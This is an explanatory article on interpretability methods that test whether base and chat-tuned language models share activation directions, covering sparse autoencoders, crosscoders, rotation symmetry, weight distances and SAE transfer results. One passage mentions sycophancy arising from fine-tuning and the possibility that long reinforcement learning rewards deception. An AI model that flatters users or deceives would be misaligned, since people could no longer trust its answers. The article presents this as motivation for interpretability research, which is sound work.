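# Shared representational bases between base and chat-tuned language models

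## What are base and chat models, and how do they represent concepts?

A base model is a language model that has finished pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict how text continues. A chat model is the same network after post-training, a shorter phase that teaches it to follow instructions and converse. Most people's AI assistants are chat models. To see what post-training changed inside the network, researchers often run the same text through both models, record the vectors each computes, and subtract the base model's vectors from the chat model's. The differences are meaningful only if the same direction represents the same concept in both models, that is, if the models share a basis.

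### From pretraining to a chat model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. During pretraining, its developers adjust the network's weights so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token actually comes next in a large collection of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of this process for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The developers then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens, weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering, in a stage they call midtraining, and on 50 or 100 billion more to get it used to long documents. The result was the base model. A base model continues text, so if the text is a question, it may answer or add more questions, since both are plausible continuations.

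Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Preference optimisation comes next, commonly as direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns to prefer the better of two candidate answers (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). Each training example is a prompt with a preferred and a less preferred response, and training raises the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the other (*WildTrace*, 2026). The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. For Olmo 3, many of the scores came from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

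Chat models also use a fixed layout, the chat template, in which special tokens mark where the user's message begins and ends and where the assistant's reply starts. Base models have no template, so when *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) compared the two kinds of model on the same requests, it gave the base model the instruction, a line break and the response in plain text.

Post-training takes less computing time than pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, pretraining, broadly defined, took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, and post-training took about nine. Those nine days include repeated runs of each stage with different settings, so a single pass through post-training would take less time.

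Base and chat training can overlap. Olmo 3's developers included instruction data and worked reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for later training, and Galichin and colleagues note that the Qwen base models were trained on a substantial amount of conversation. Comparing a base model with its chat version therefore captures only what changed after the point the developer labeled "base".

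### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of several dozen layers that process every token of a text. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then takes in the current vectors, computes something, and adds its result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. For one token,

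$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(\ell-1)} + u^{(\ell)},$$

where $x^{(\ell)}$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $u^{(\ell)}$ is whatever that layer contributed. Unrolled, the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. What one layer adds stays there for every later layer to use, unless some layer in between cancels it.

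Each layer has an attention mechanism that moves information between tokens. The vector at each position can draw on all earlier positions but no later ones, so the model builds its prediction of the next token in the vector at the prompt's last token.

An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token. A 1,000-token text in a model with 26 layers therefore produces 26,000 activations, each a point in the same high-dimensional space.

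The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no built-in meaning. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. It therefore usually makes little sense to ask what a single coordinate represents, and two networks with separate random starting points have no particular reason to share coordinates. A chat model has more reason to share its base model's coordinates, because it starts from that model's weights.

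### Concepts as directions

If single coordinates carry no meaning, directions may. The classic evidence comes from word vectors: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen", as if one fixed step through the space meant "male to female". Generalised, the idea is that an activation is approximately a weighted sum,

$$x \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 d_3 + \dots$$

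Each $d_i$ is a direction that represents one concept, and $a_i$ is how strongly that concept is present. A concept represented this way is called a feature. A French text about programming might be represented as 2 times a "French" direction plus 3 times a "programming" direction, plus many smaller terms. Only the last step, adding these terms, is linear, but recognizing from the raw text that it is French can take any amount of nonlinear computation.

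Researchers disagree about how far this holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. The strong version is false because some transformers represent the days of the week as points around a circle. The weak version has plenty of support. For example, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it made the model write more about the bridge.

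Whether a concept appears to be represented linearly can depend on how it is defined. One experiment in the survey used a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. The experimenters trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers that predict a property from an activation, to tell whether a square held a black or a white stone. These probes were only 62 to 75% accurate, but accuracy reached 99% when the question was "my stone or your stone". The information was already there as a direction, but in terms of whose stone it was instead of its colour. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a given model, layer, definition of the concept and dataset. That seems right, and it means that evidence about one concept does not automatically apply to another.

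Directions need a measure of agreement, and the usual one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

For $a = (3,4)$ and $b = (4,3)$, the dot product is $12 + 12 = 24$ and both lengths are 5, so the cosine similarity is $24/25 = 0.96$. For $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$ it is exactly 1, because they differ only in length, which cosine similarity ignores. Perpendicular vectors have a similarity of 0, and opposite vectors have a similarity of −1.

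In a space of 2,500 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a value of 0.3 already signals some relation. Two estimates of the same concept's direction in the same model rarely reach a cosine of 1. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared two standard methods of finding a direction. For compassion, the cosine between the two resulting directions was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 and 0.80, and 0.80 is an angle of 37 degrees. A cosine of 0.8 between a base model's direction and a chat model's may therefore result from the choice of method alone.

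### Finding a direction from examples

The simplest of these methods is the difference in means. Collect activations for texts where the concept is present and for texts where it is absent, average each group, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}.$$

Suppose that activations have two coordinates, and that two true statements give $(5,2)$ and $(5,6)$ while two false ones give $(1,2)$ and $(1,6)$. The means are $(5,4)$ and $(1,4)$, and their difference is $(4,0)$. The second coordinate, which might track sentence length, has the same mean in both groups, so it cancels. If both false statements had been long ones, at $(1,6)$, the difference would be $(4,-2)$, and the truth direction would partly reflect length. Careful studies therefore use matched pairs of texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible.

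A trained probe's direction can differ from the direction that represents a concept, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth*. Suppose truth lies along $(1,0)$ and an unrelated feature that varies a lot lies along $(1,1)$. To classify truth accurately, a probe must ignore the second feature, and it can do so fully only by reading along $(1,-1)$, which is perpendicular to that feature. The probe is then very accurate, but its direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with the truth direction. On balanced data, the difference in means recovers $(1,0)$. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's direction a filter, the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, and the difference in means a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. In experiments on Llama 2 models, Marks and Tegmark found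 that difference-in-means probes generalised about as well as others and identified directions with more causal influence on the model's output. The refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests, is also computed as a difference in means.

### More features than dimensions

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model surely needs more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.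 At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it causes interference. If five features point to the corners of a pentagon, neighbouring features are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31. When one is active, a reading along its neighbour's direction therefore shows 31% of its strength, even though the neighbour is absent. The network can filter out most of this noise if features are rarely active together. High-dimensional spaces can hold many more features with little interference, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

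Superposition makes activations hard to interpret. There may be far more features than coordinates, their directions overlap slightly, and researchers don't start with a list of the features.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to learn the list. It is a small separate network that takes an activation $x$ and tries to rebuild it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

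$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. It subtracts an offset, scores the activation against every dictionary entry, and sets negative scores to zero (that is all ReLU does). The entries are latents, and $z$ holds one activation strength for each. The second equation, the decoder, multiplies each latent's strength by its decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds everything up to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

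$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. It also shrinks the strengths that should stay large, a known defect.

The TopK variant drops the penalty and trains on reconstruction error alone. It keeps the $k$ largest scores for each activation and zeroes the others, so the experimenter sets the number of active latents directly. For example, suppose the dictionary contains three unit vectors in two dimensions, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, with $k = 1$ and input $x = (3.1, 4.1)$. If there are no offsets and the encoder uses the same vectors, the scores are 3.1, 4.1 and 5.14. Only the third latent stays active, and the reconstruction is $5.14 \times (0.6, 0.8) \approx (3.08, 4.11)$, which is close to $x$ with one latent instead of two.

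Real dictionaries are much larger. The SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 3 models have between about 16,000 and a million latents (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*), and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. Training the earlier Gemma 2 set took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, and almost all of it went on base models, which is a strong practical reason to reuse a base model's SAE on the chat model. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced that set, calls dictionary entries "latents" to distinguish them from the "features" that the language model itself is thought to use. The distinction matters because a latent is a guess about a feature and can be wrong.

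Three scores are standard. L0 is the average number of active latents per token; for the Gemma 3 SAEs it ranges from about 10 to 150. Unexplained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{unexplained variance} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}.$$

A score of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0.2 means that the SAE misses a fifth of the variance. The last score tests whether the missing part affects the language model's predictions. The experimenter replaces the activation with its reconstruction, runs the later layers on it, and measures how much the next-token loss rises. Small errors can raise the loss substantially, because earlier layers can affect later ones only through the residual stream.

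These numbers are hard to interpret on their own. When Gao and colleagues spliced a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to a baseline that replaced the activation with zeros. But the spliced model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Good reconstruction also does not guarantee meaningful latents. A dictionary with unlimited entries could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by storing each one as its own latent, but this would not explain anything about the activations.

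### Why subtract?

Suppose that at some token the base model's activation is $2 d_{\text{French}} + 3 d_{\text{code}}$, and the chat model's activation for the same text, layer and token is $2 d_{\text{French}} + 3 d_{\text{code}} + 4 d_{\text{refuse}}$. The activation difference is $4 d_{\text{refuse}}$. Subtraction is appealing because, as in this example, it can cancel what the models share and leave only what post-training added.

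Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, argue that studying what fine-tuning changes is more tractable than studying a whole model, because fine-tuning uses far less compute than pretraining and so its effects should be limited in scope. Some troubling behaviour also comes from fine-tuning, and they cite sycophancy and the possibility that long reinforcement learning could reward deception. Studying the changes also bears on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns what it knows in pretraining and that post-training mostly teaches it the format and style of its answers. If that is right, the difference between the base and chat models' activations should be small and fairly simple. Outside researchers can compare the two models only if the developer has released both sets of weights, so nearly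 all the experiments use open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

The French component cancelled in the example because $d_{\text{French}}$ was the same vector in both models. If post-training had rotated it by even 20 degrees, the subtraction would have left a remainder about a third as long as the original French component, which would look like something new.

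## What does subtracting one model's activations from the other's assume?

Take one token of one text, and write the base model's activation there as a sum of features, each with a strength $a_i$ and a direction $d_i$ of length 1. In the chat model the same features may have new strengths $a_i'$ and new directions $d_i'$, and there may be further features that the base model lacks, with strengths $c_j$ and directions $e_j$:

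$$x^{\text{base}} = \sum_i a_i d_i, \qquad x^{\text{chat}} = \sum_i a_i' d_i' + \sum_j c_j e_j.$$

Subtract the first from the second, then add and remove $a_i' d_i$ for every old feature. The activation difference splits into three parts:

$$\Delta = \underbrace{\sum_i (a_i' - a_i)\,d_i}_{\text{changed strengths}} + \underbrace{\sum_i a_i'\,(d_i' - d_i)}_{\text{moved directions}} + \underbrace{\sum_j c_j e_j}_{\text{new features}}.$$

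Features that post-training silenced contribute $-a_i d_i$ to the part of the difference that comes from changed strengths. Only this part consists of base-model directions, so a dictionary learned from the base model describes only this part correctly. But subtraction returns a single vector, and we can't tell from it which part a given component came from.

### What a rotated feature leaves behind

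Suppose the base model represents "this text is French" along the first axis with strength 10, and post-training rotates that direction 20 degrees towards the second axis without changing the strength. The base activation is $(10, 0)$ and the chat activation is $(10\cos 20°, 10\sin 20°) = (9.40, 3.42)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.94, high enough that many researchers would call the two directions the same. The difference, $(-0.60, 3.42)$, has length 3.47. If post-training had instead kept the direction and raised the strength from 10 to 12, the difference would have been $(2, 0)$, with length 2.

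Suppose the base model also has a feature for formal tone along the second axis. Someone reading the difference with the base model's dictionary would wrongly conclude that French weakened slightly and that formality rose by 3.42. The difference is also proportional to the strength of the French feature, so it appears only on French text and looks like a clean, interpretable new feature.

If a feature of strength $a$ turns by an angle $\theta$ between the two models, subtraction leaves a remainder of length $2a\sin(\theta/2)$. A turn of 11.5 degrees, which is a cosine of 0.98, leaves as large a remainder as a 20% change in strength. Small turns in many features also add up. If 50 features are active at strength 10 and each turns by 5 degrees in its own unrelated direction, each leaves a remainder of 0.87 and together they leave about 6.2, which is more than a new feature of strength 4 would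 contribute.

A change of overall scale causes a milder problem. Minder and colleagues observed that activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B are longer than in the base version. If every chat activation were 1.1 times the base activation, the difference would contain every feature in the text at a tenth of its strength. A base dictionary would decompose this difference correctly, but the result would be useless, because each layer normalises the activation's length before using it, so the scaling would not change the model's behaviour.

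How much of this a researcher can untangle depends on the tool. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares two kinds of dictionary on a model with 360 million parameters. One is an SAE whose only input is the activation difference. A new feature and a turned feature reach it in the same form, as a direction that appears on certain tokens. The other is a crosscoder, which takes both activations at once and rebuilds them as

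$$\tilde{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{x}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

Both models share the strength $f_j$, but each has its own decoder vector and constant offset $b$. A feature whose direction differs between the models should therefore get two vectors that point in different directions, a feature that is always twice as strong in the chat model should get a chat vector twice as long, and a new feature should get a base vector of zero. A single latent can't represent a feature that is active on different tokens in the two models, because the latent has only one strength per token.

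### Four claims that sound alike

The claim that a base model and a chat model "have the same representations" may mean any of four things, and each needs a different kind of experiment.

Subtraction assumes that the models use the same coordinates, meaning $d_i' = d_i$ for the features they share. Researchers test this by using something from one model in the other without translation. They run the base model's SAE on the chat model's activations, insert one model's activations into the other's later layers, or compute a concept's direction separately in each model and take the cosine between the two.

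A weaker assumption is that the models have the same features up to a linear map, so that some matrix $M$ gives $d_i' = M d_i$ for every feature. Researchers test this by fitting $M$ on one set of texts and checking it on another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted such maps, plus a constant offset, between models of different sizes. When they mapped GPT-2 small's activations into the later layers of GPT-2 medium, the next-token loss was 3.08, against 2.77 for GPT-2 medium alone. From Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B the loss was 3.28 against 2.36, and a transferred SAE left 21 to 42% of the variance unexplained. The models of different sizes therefore have a good deal in common, but their activations can't be subtracted because the vectors have different numbers of coordinates. For a base and chat pair, the informative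 comparison is between the fitted map and no map. If the fitted map does much better on new text, the features have moved and raw subtraction will mislead.

Feature drift means that the same features are active at different times or strengths, with $d_i' = d_i$ but $a_i' \neq a_i$. To measure it, researchers run the same text through both models, encode both sets of activations with one fixed dictionary, and compare each latent's strength. This method assumes that the models share coordinates. In the French example, a fixed dictionary would give 9.40 where it had given 10, and the experimenter would wrongly record feature drift.

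The remaining claim is that the chat model has new features. To find them, researchers look for parts of its activations that the base model's dictionary fails to reconstruct, or train a crosscoder and look for latents with no base vector. It is difficult to tell whether fine-tuning created these features, because an SAE trained on web text may lack a latent for something the base model represents if that text never included it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a remedy in which researchers continue training a base SAE in stages, first on the base model with the fine-tuning data, then on the tuned model with the base data, and finally on the tuned model with the fine-tuning data. Changing the data and the model separately helps show which one made a latent appear.

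New features are compatible with a shared basis, because the third part of the difference can be large while the second is zero. A common hypothesis is that post-training mostly shifts and repurposes what the base model already has, which would put nearly all of the difference in the first part. In 2025, Minder and colleagues wrote that conclusive evidence for this hypothesis was still missing.

### Why separately trained models do not share coordinates

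Because the residual stream can be rotated without changing what a model does, two models trained from separate random starting points have no reason to share a basis. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, derive this symmetry step by step. Write an activation as a row vector, so that one layer computes

$$X_{\ell+1} = X_\ell + F_\ell\big(\mathrm{norm}(X_\ell)\big),$$

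where norm is RMSNorm, the step that rescales an activation to a standard length before the layer reads it. Now choose any rotation matrix $G$ and edit the weights in two ways. Multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by $G$ on the output side, so that each contribution arrives rotated. Then put $G^\top$ in front of every matrix that reads from the stream. Rescaling a vector doesn't change its direction, so $\mathrm{norm}(XG) = \mathrm{norm}(X)\,G$, and since $GG^\top = I$, each reading matrix receives exactly what it received before. Every activation in the edited model is $XG$ instead of $X$, and its predictions are the same.

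A copy of a model can behave identically to the original even though its activations have been randomly rotated. In a high-dimensional space, a random rotation makes an activation almost perpendicular to what it was, so subtracting the original's activation from the copy's gives a difference about 1.41 times as long as the activation itself. All of that difference belongs to the "moved directions" part.

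Two complications qualify the argument, but neither gives two separately initialised models any reason to agree on which direction means "French". First, most current models multiply each coordinate by a learned gain during normalisation. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proved that if those gains stay where they are, the only rotations or reflections that leave the model's function unchanged are reorderings of the coordinates and flips of their signs. Folding each gain into the matrix that follows it restores full rotational freedom, and Li and Shen show that this step is exact. Second, individual coordinates do have some significance. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, provisionally traced this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately.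 A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why with a thought experiment. If you rotate a network's parameters, train it, and rotate back, plain gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

In practice, separately trained models don't share the same activation coordinates. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model, each trained on the same data from a different random start. When an SAE trained on one copy was applied to another, its unexplained variance was above 1 from the third layer onwards, which is worse than guessing the average activation. Correcting for a single rotation between the two copies, fitted on one batch of activations, reduced unexplained variance to between 0.01 and 0.15. The fitted rotations were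 indistinguishable from random ones.

This is hard to reconcile with another of McCann's findings, that when separate SAEs were trained on each copy, over 99% of decoder vectors at the middle layers had a match in the other copy's SAE with a cosine above 0.5. A random rotation should have rotated the decoder vectors too. SAEs would also match this way if they started from the same random dictionary and kept much of it, so comparing two dictionaries is a poor substitute for running one of them on the other model.

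The idea that separately trained models differ only by a rotation also holds less well beyond small models trained on identical data. Sweeney compared Qwen2-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which were pretrained separately. On held-out text, the unexplained variance was 1.97 with no map, 0.85 with the best rotation and 0.53 with a general linear map.

### What a chat model inherits

A chat model starts with the base model's coordinates, and there is reason to expect gradient descent to leave them roughly unchanged. Rotating the whole residual stream doesn't change the model's predictions or its loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction. This argument is weaker for Adam, which scales each weight's update separately. It also doesn't apply to individual features. Rotating only the direction that represents French, for example, does change predictions, so training may well rotate it.

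Sweeney tested whether instruction-tuned models inherit their base models' coordinates. For each coordinate, he recorded its values in both models over the same text, then paired the coordinates one to one to make the correlations as high as possible. In the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-360M and Llama-3.2-1B, every coordinate was paired with the same coordinate in the base model. This rules out scrambling, but the test can miss smaller changes. A coordinate that had rotated by 20 degrees would still resemble the original more than any other coordinate, so it would pass.

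Common ancestry doesn't guarantee a shared basis either, because it also matters how much training separates the two models. McCann took two checkpoints from a single Pythia-70m pretraining run, at steps 3,000 and 143,000, and trained an SAE on one of them. The SAE left 9% of the variance unexplained on its own checkpoint and 186% on the other, which is worse than predicting the average. A fitted rotation reduced the 186% to 27%. The basis had drifted about half as far as a random rotation would have taken it. Step 3,000 is 2% of the way through pretraining, when a model is still changing quickly, so post-training is a much milder change.

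### How far post-training moves the weights

The usual measure is relative Frobenius distance. Treat a weight matrix as one long list of numbers, and divide the length of the change by the length of the original:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\|W^{\text{base}} - W^{\text{chat}}\|_F}{\|W^{\text{base}}\|_F}.$$

A value of 0.05 means that the change is 5% as long as the weights. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, averaged this over all the layers of eight pairs:

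| Base and chat pair | Mean relative distance |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.045 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.049 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.110 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.156 |

Nearly every weight matrix changed, but the cosine similarity between the weights before and after tuning stayed at 0.99 or above in all eight pairs. The reported distances are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, since Wang gives Mistral's as 0.006 in one place and 0.016 in another. In two of the three families, the weights of older releases moved further. Mistral-7B-v0.1 moved by 0.140, and the first-generation Gemma 2B pair, on which SAE transfer fails, moved by 0.610.

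*How fine can fine-tuning be?* (2020) found that fine-tuning on standard language tasks took between 100 and 10,000 update steps and left the weights much closer to the pretrained ones than two random initialisations are to each other. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested four methods of detecting a model's ancestry from its weights on more than 110 model pairs. All four gave high similarity scores to models with a common base.

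Averaging weights is a more telling test, because it works only when two models use the same coordinates. If one model writes "French" along the first axis and the other along the second, the averaged model writes half of it along each, and its layers read neither properly. Sweeney reordered TinyLlama's coordinates and flipped some signs, which leaves its predictions unchanged, then interpolated linearly between the original and relabelled weights. At the worst point, the next-token loss was 6.36 higher than at either end. With the relabelling undone, the excess was zero. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) ran the same kind of test on DistilGPT-2 and a model of the same design trained from scratch on other data, and every intermediate model failed at basic language tasks.

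Base and chat models mostly pass this test. When Wang interpolated between the two sets of weights for Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the loss on ordinary text fell steadily from the chat end to the base end. For Llama-3.2-1B, the loss instead rose by about 2.7. Wang traced the rise to the last layer, while the middle layers stayed flat. For that pair, at least, subtracting activations seems more trustworthy in the middle of the network than near the output.

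### Few parameters can do the work

Another line of evidence concerns how much freedom fine-tuning needs. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, froze a pretrained model's weights $\theta_0$ and let training choose only a short vector $z$ of $d$ numbers, which a fixed random projection $P$ spread over all the weights:

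$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(z).$$

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of parameters, it was 207 for recognising paraphrases and 774 for recognising duplicate questions, a larger task. It fell as pretraining went on and tended to be lower in larger models. This suggests that the model had already learned most of what these tasks require during pretraining.

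Recent work on reinforcement learning supports the same conclusion. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the change in each weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices, and its rank is the number of columns in each. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that in reinforcement learning LoRA performs about as well as updating every weight, even at the smallest ranks. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) tests smaller updates still, under one kilobyte, on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

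Low-rank weight changes would help in finding a shared basis. A rank-1 change has the form $\Delta W = uv^\top$, so for any input $x$ the extra output is $(v^\top x)\,u$, a multiple of one fixed vector. Each matrix could then add only one direction to the stream, and researchers could list them all. These experiments show how low the rank of an update could be, but ordinary post-training doesn't produce low-rank updates. When Wang tried to compress the actual weight differences of three Qwen2.5 pairs into low-rank form with an error of at most 5%, the compressed version took more space than the original in 87 of 88 layers. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning changes only 5 to 30% of the parameters, yet the changes are nearly full-rank. Much of that change may be irrelevant to behaviour, but it still affects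 the activations that a researcher subtracts.

Intrinsic dimension doesn't bound the activation change either, because 200 numbers passed through a random projection change every weight in the model, and a single number is enough to specify a rotation.

### Do small weight changes keep the activations close?

They don't have to. Suppose post-training changes a matrix from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, and changes in earlier layers have already shifted its input from $x$ to $x + \Delta x$. Its output then changes by

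$$\Delta W\,x + W\,\Delta x + \Delta W\,\Delta x.$$

The first term depends on how $\Delta W$ lines up with the input. If $W$ were the identity matrix in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, its Frobenius norm would be $\sqrt{2304} = 48$, and Gemma's relative distance of 0.049 would allow a change of norm 2.35. That change would alter a typical output by about 5% if it were spread evenly over all directions, but if it were concentrated on one input direction, it would add a vector 2.35 times as long as the original output to any input along that direction.

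The same arithmetic applies to rotation. Turning one feature by 20 degrees and leaving the rest alone requires a $\Delta W$ of length only 0.347, a relative distance of 0.007. That is about the same as the table gives for Mistral, the pair that moved least. A distance of 0.049 would allow 46 such turns in a single matrix. Real weight matrices are nothing like the identity, so these numbers show only what the distance permits, but that is enough to show that a small distance does not guarantee unchanged features.

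The second term carries changes forward from layer to layer. Wang measured this indirectly on two Qwen2.5 pairs by running 100 inputs through the chat model with and without the base model's layers swapped in. In the middle of the network, each layer multiplied the discrepancy by a factor between 0.7 and 2.2, with larger spikes in the first layer and the last few. Wang reads this as linear growth, but if the factors multiply from one layer to the next, an average of 1.1 over 28 layers would enlarge a discrepancy 14-fold.

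Post-training changed Mistral-7B-v0.3's weights by about 1%, which was enough to turn a model that continues text into one that follows instructions. The two models' activations must therefore differ enough at some tokens to change the output.

Weight distance can also overstate how much a model's basis has changed. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was made by further pretraining the Qwen2.5 base model on mathematics. Wang found that Math and Coder models of this kind had cosines of only 0.52 to 0.75 with their base weights, and that averaging the Math model's weights with the base model's ruined its predictions. But when Sweeney matched coordinates between the 1.5B base and Math models, 96.2% paired with themselves, and applying the base model's SAE directly to the Math model gave a lower error (0.67) than any fitted rotation or reordering (0.82 to 1.12). An error of 0.67 is still a poor reconstruction,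 so most of what changed between these two models was not a rotation of the whole basis.

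## Can features learned from the base model describe the chat model?

A direct test for a shared basis is to train an SAE on the base model and run it, unchanged, on the chat model's activations. If post-training had rotated the whole residual stream, the SAE would fail completely, as SAEs do between separately trained copies of Pythia-70m. If the directions stayed where they were, it should work almost as well as it does on the base model. Researchers say that an SAE transfers if it passes this test. SAEs transfer for most base and chat pairs, but it is much less clear what this implies about individual features.

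### The first transfer test

Four researchers published the first test of this kind in 2024, on Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5-0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B, each paired with its chat version. For every pair they trained one SAE on the base model and one on the chat model. Both SAEs read the residual stream at a middle layer, and both learned from the Pile, a large public text collection. The researchers then ran each SAE on both models, using 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of Pile text with no chat template, and left out a few tokens with unusually long activations. For Mistral at layer 16, they found:

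| SAE trained on | Applied to | Active latents per token (L0) | Loss without SAE | Loss with SAE | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 1.51 | 1.63 | 31.9% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 47.4% |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 30.8% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 39.1% |

The chat model's next-token loss was 1.70 on its own, 1.78 with the chat SAE and 1.80 with the base SAE, so the two SAEs are almost interchangeable by that measure. But the base SAE used 25% more latents per token and left 39% of the variance unexplained, compared with 31% for the chat SAE. The researchers concluded that the two models' residual streams are often extremely similar, and that a base SAE can probably be used to interpret the chat model. The loss figures support this conclusion better than the variance figures do.

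Their main score was the share of loss recovered, relative to replacing the activation with zeros. On the chat model, the chat SAE scored 99.01% and the base SAE scored 98.85%. Almost any SAE scores well on this measure, because replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss to 10.37. On the base model, the chat SAE scored 96.8% even though it raised the loss by 0.28, more than twice as much as the base SAE did.

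Loss is also a weak measure here because post-training pulls a chat model towards conversation, so it predicts ordinary web text less well than its base model does. A reconstruction that drops part of what post-training added might therefore improve the chat model's predictions on that text. Something like this may have happened with Qwen1.5-0.5B. The base SAE raised the chat model's loss by 0.24, compared with 0.43 for the chat model's own SAE, but it left 41% of the variance unexplained, compared with 24% for the chat SAE. In a case like this, I would trust the variance more than the loss.

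Transfer was also asymmetric in Mistral. The chat SAE explained about 16 points less variance on the base model than the base model's own SAE did, while the base SAE explained about 8 points less on the chat model than the chat model's own SAE did. If post-training only added features, the chat SAE should transfer better, because its dictionary would contain every base direction plus some extras, though web text may seldom activate those extras. The asymmetry was reversed in Qwen1.5, where the chat SAE lost 4.5 points on the base model and the base SAE lost 17 on the chat model.

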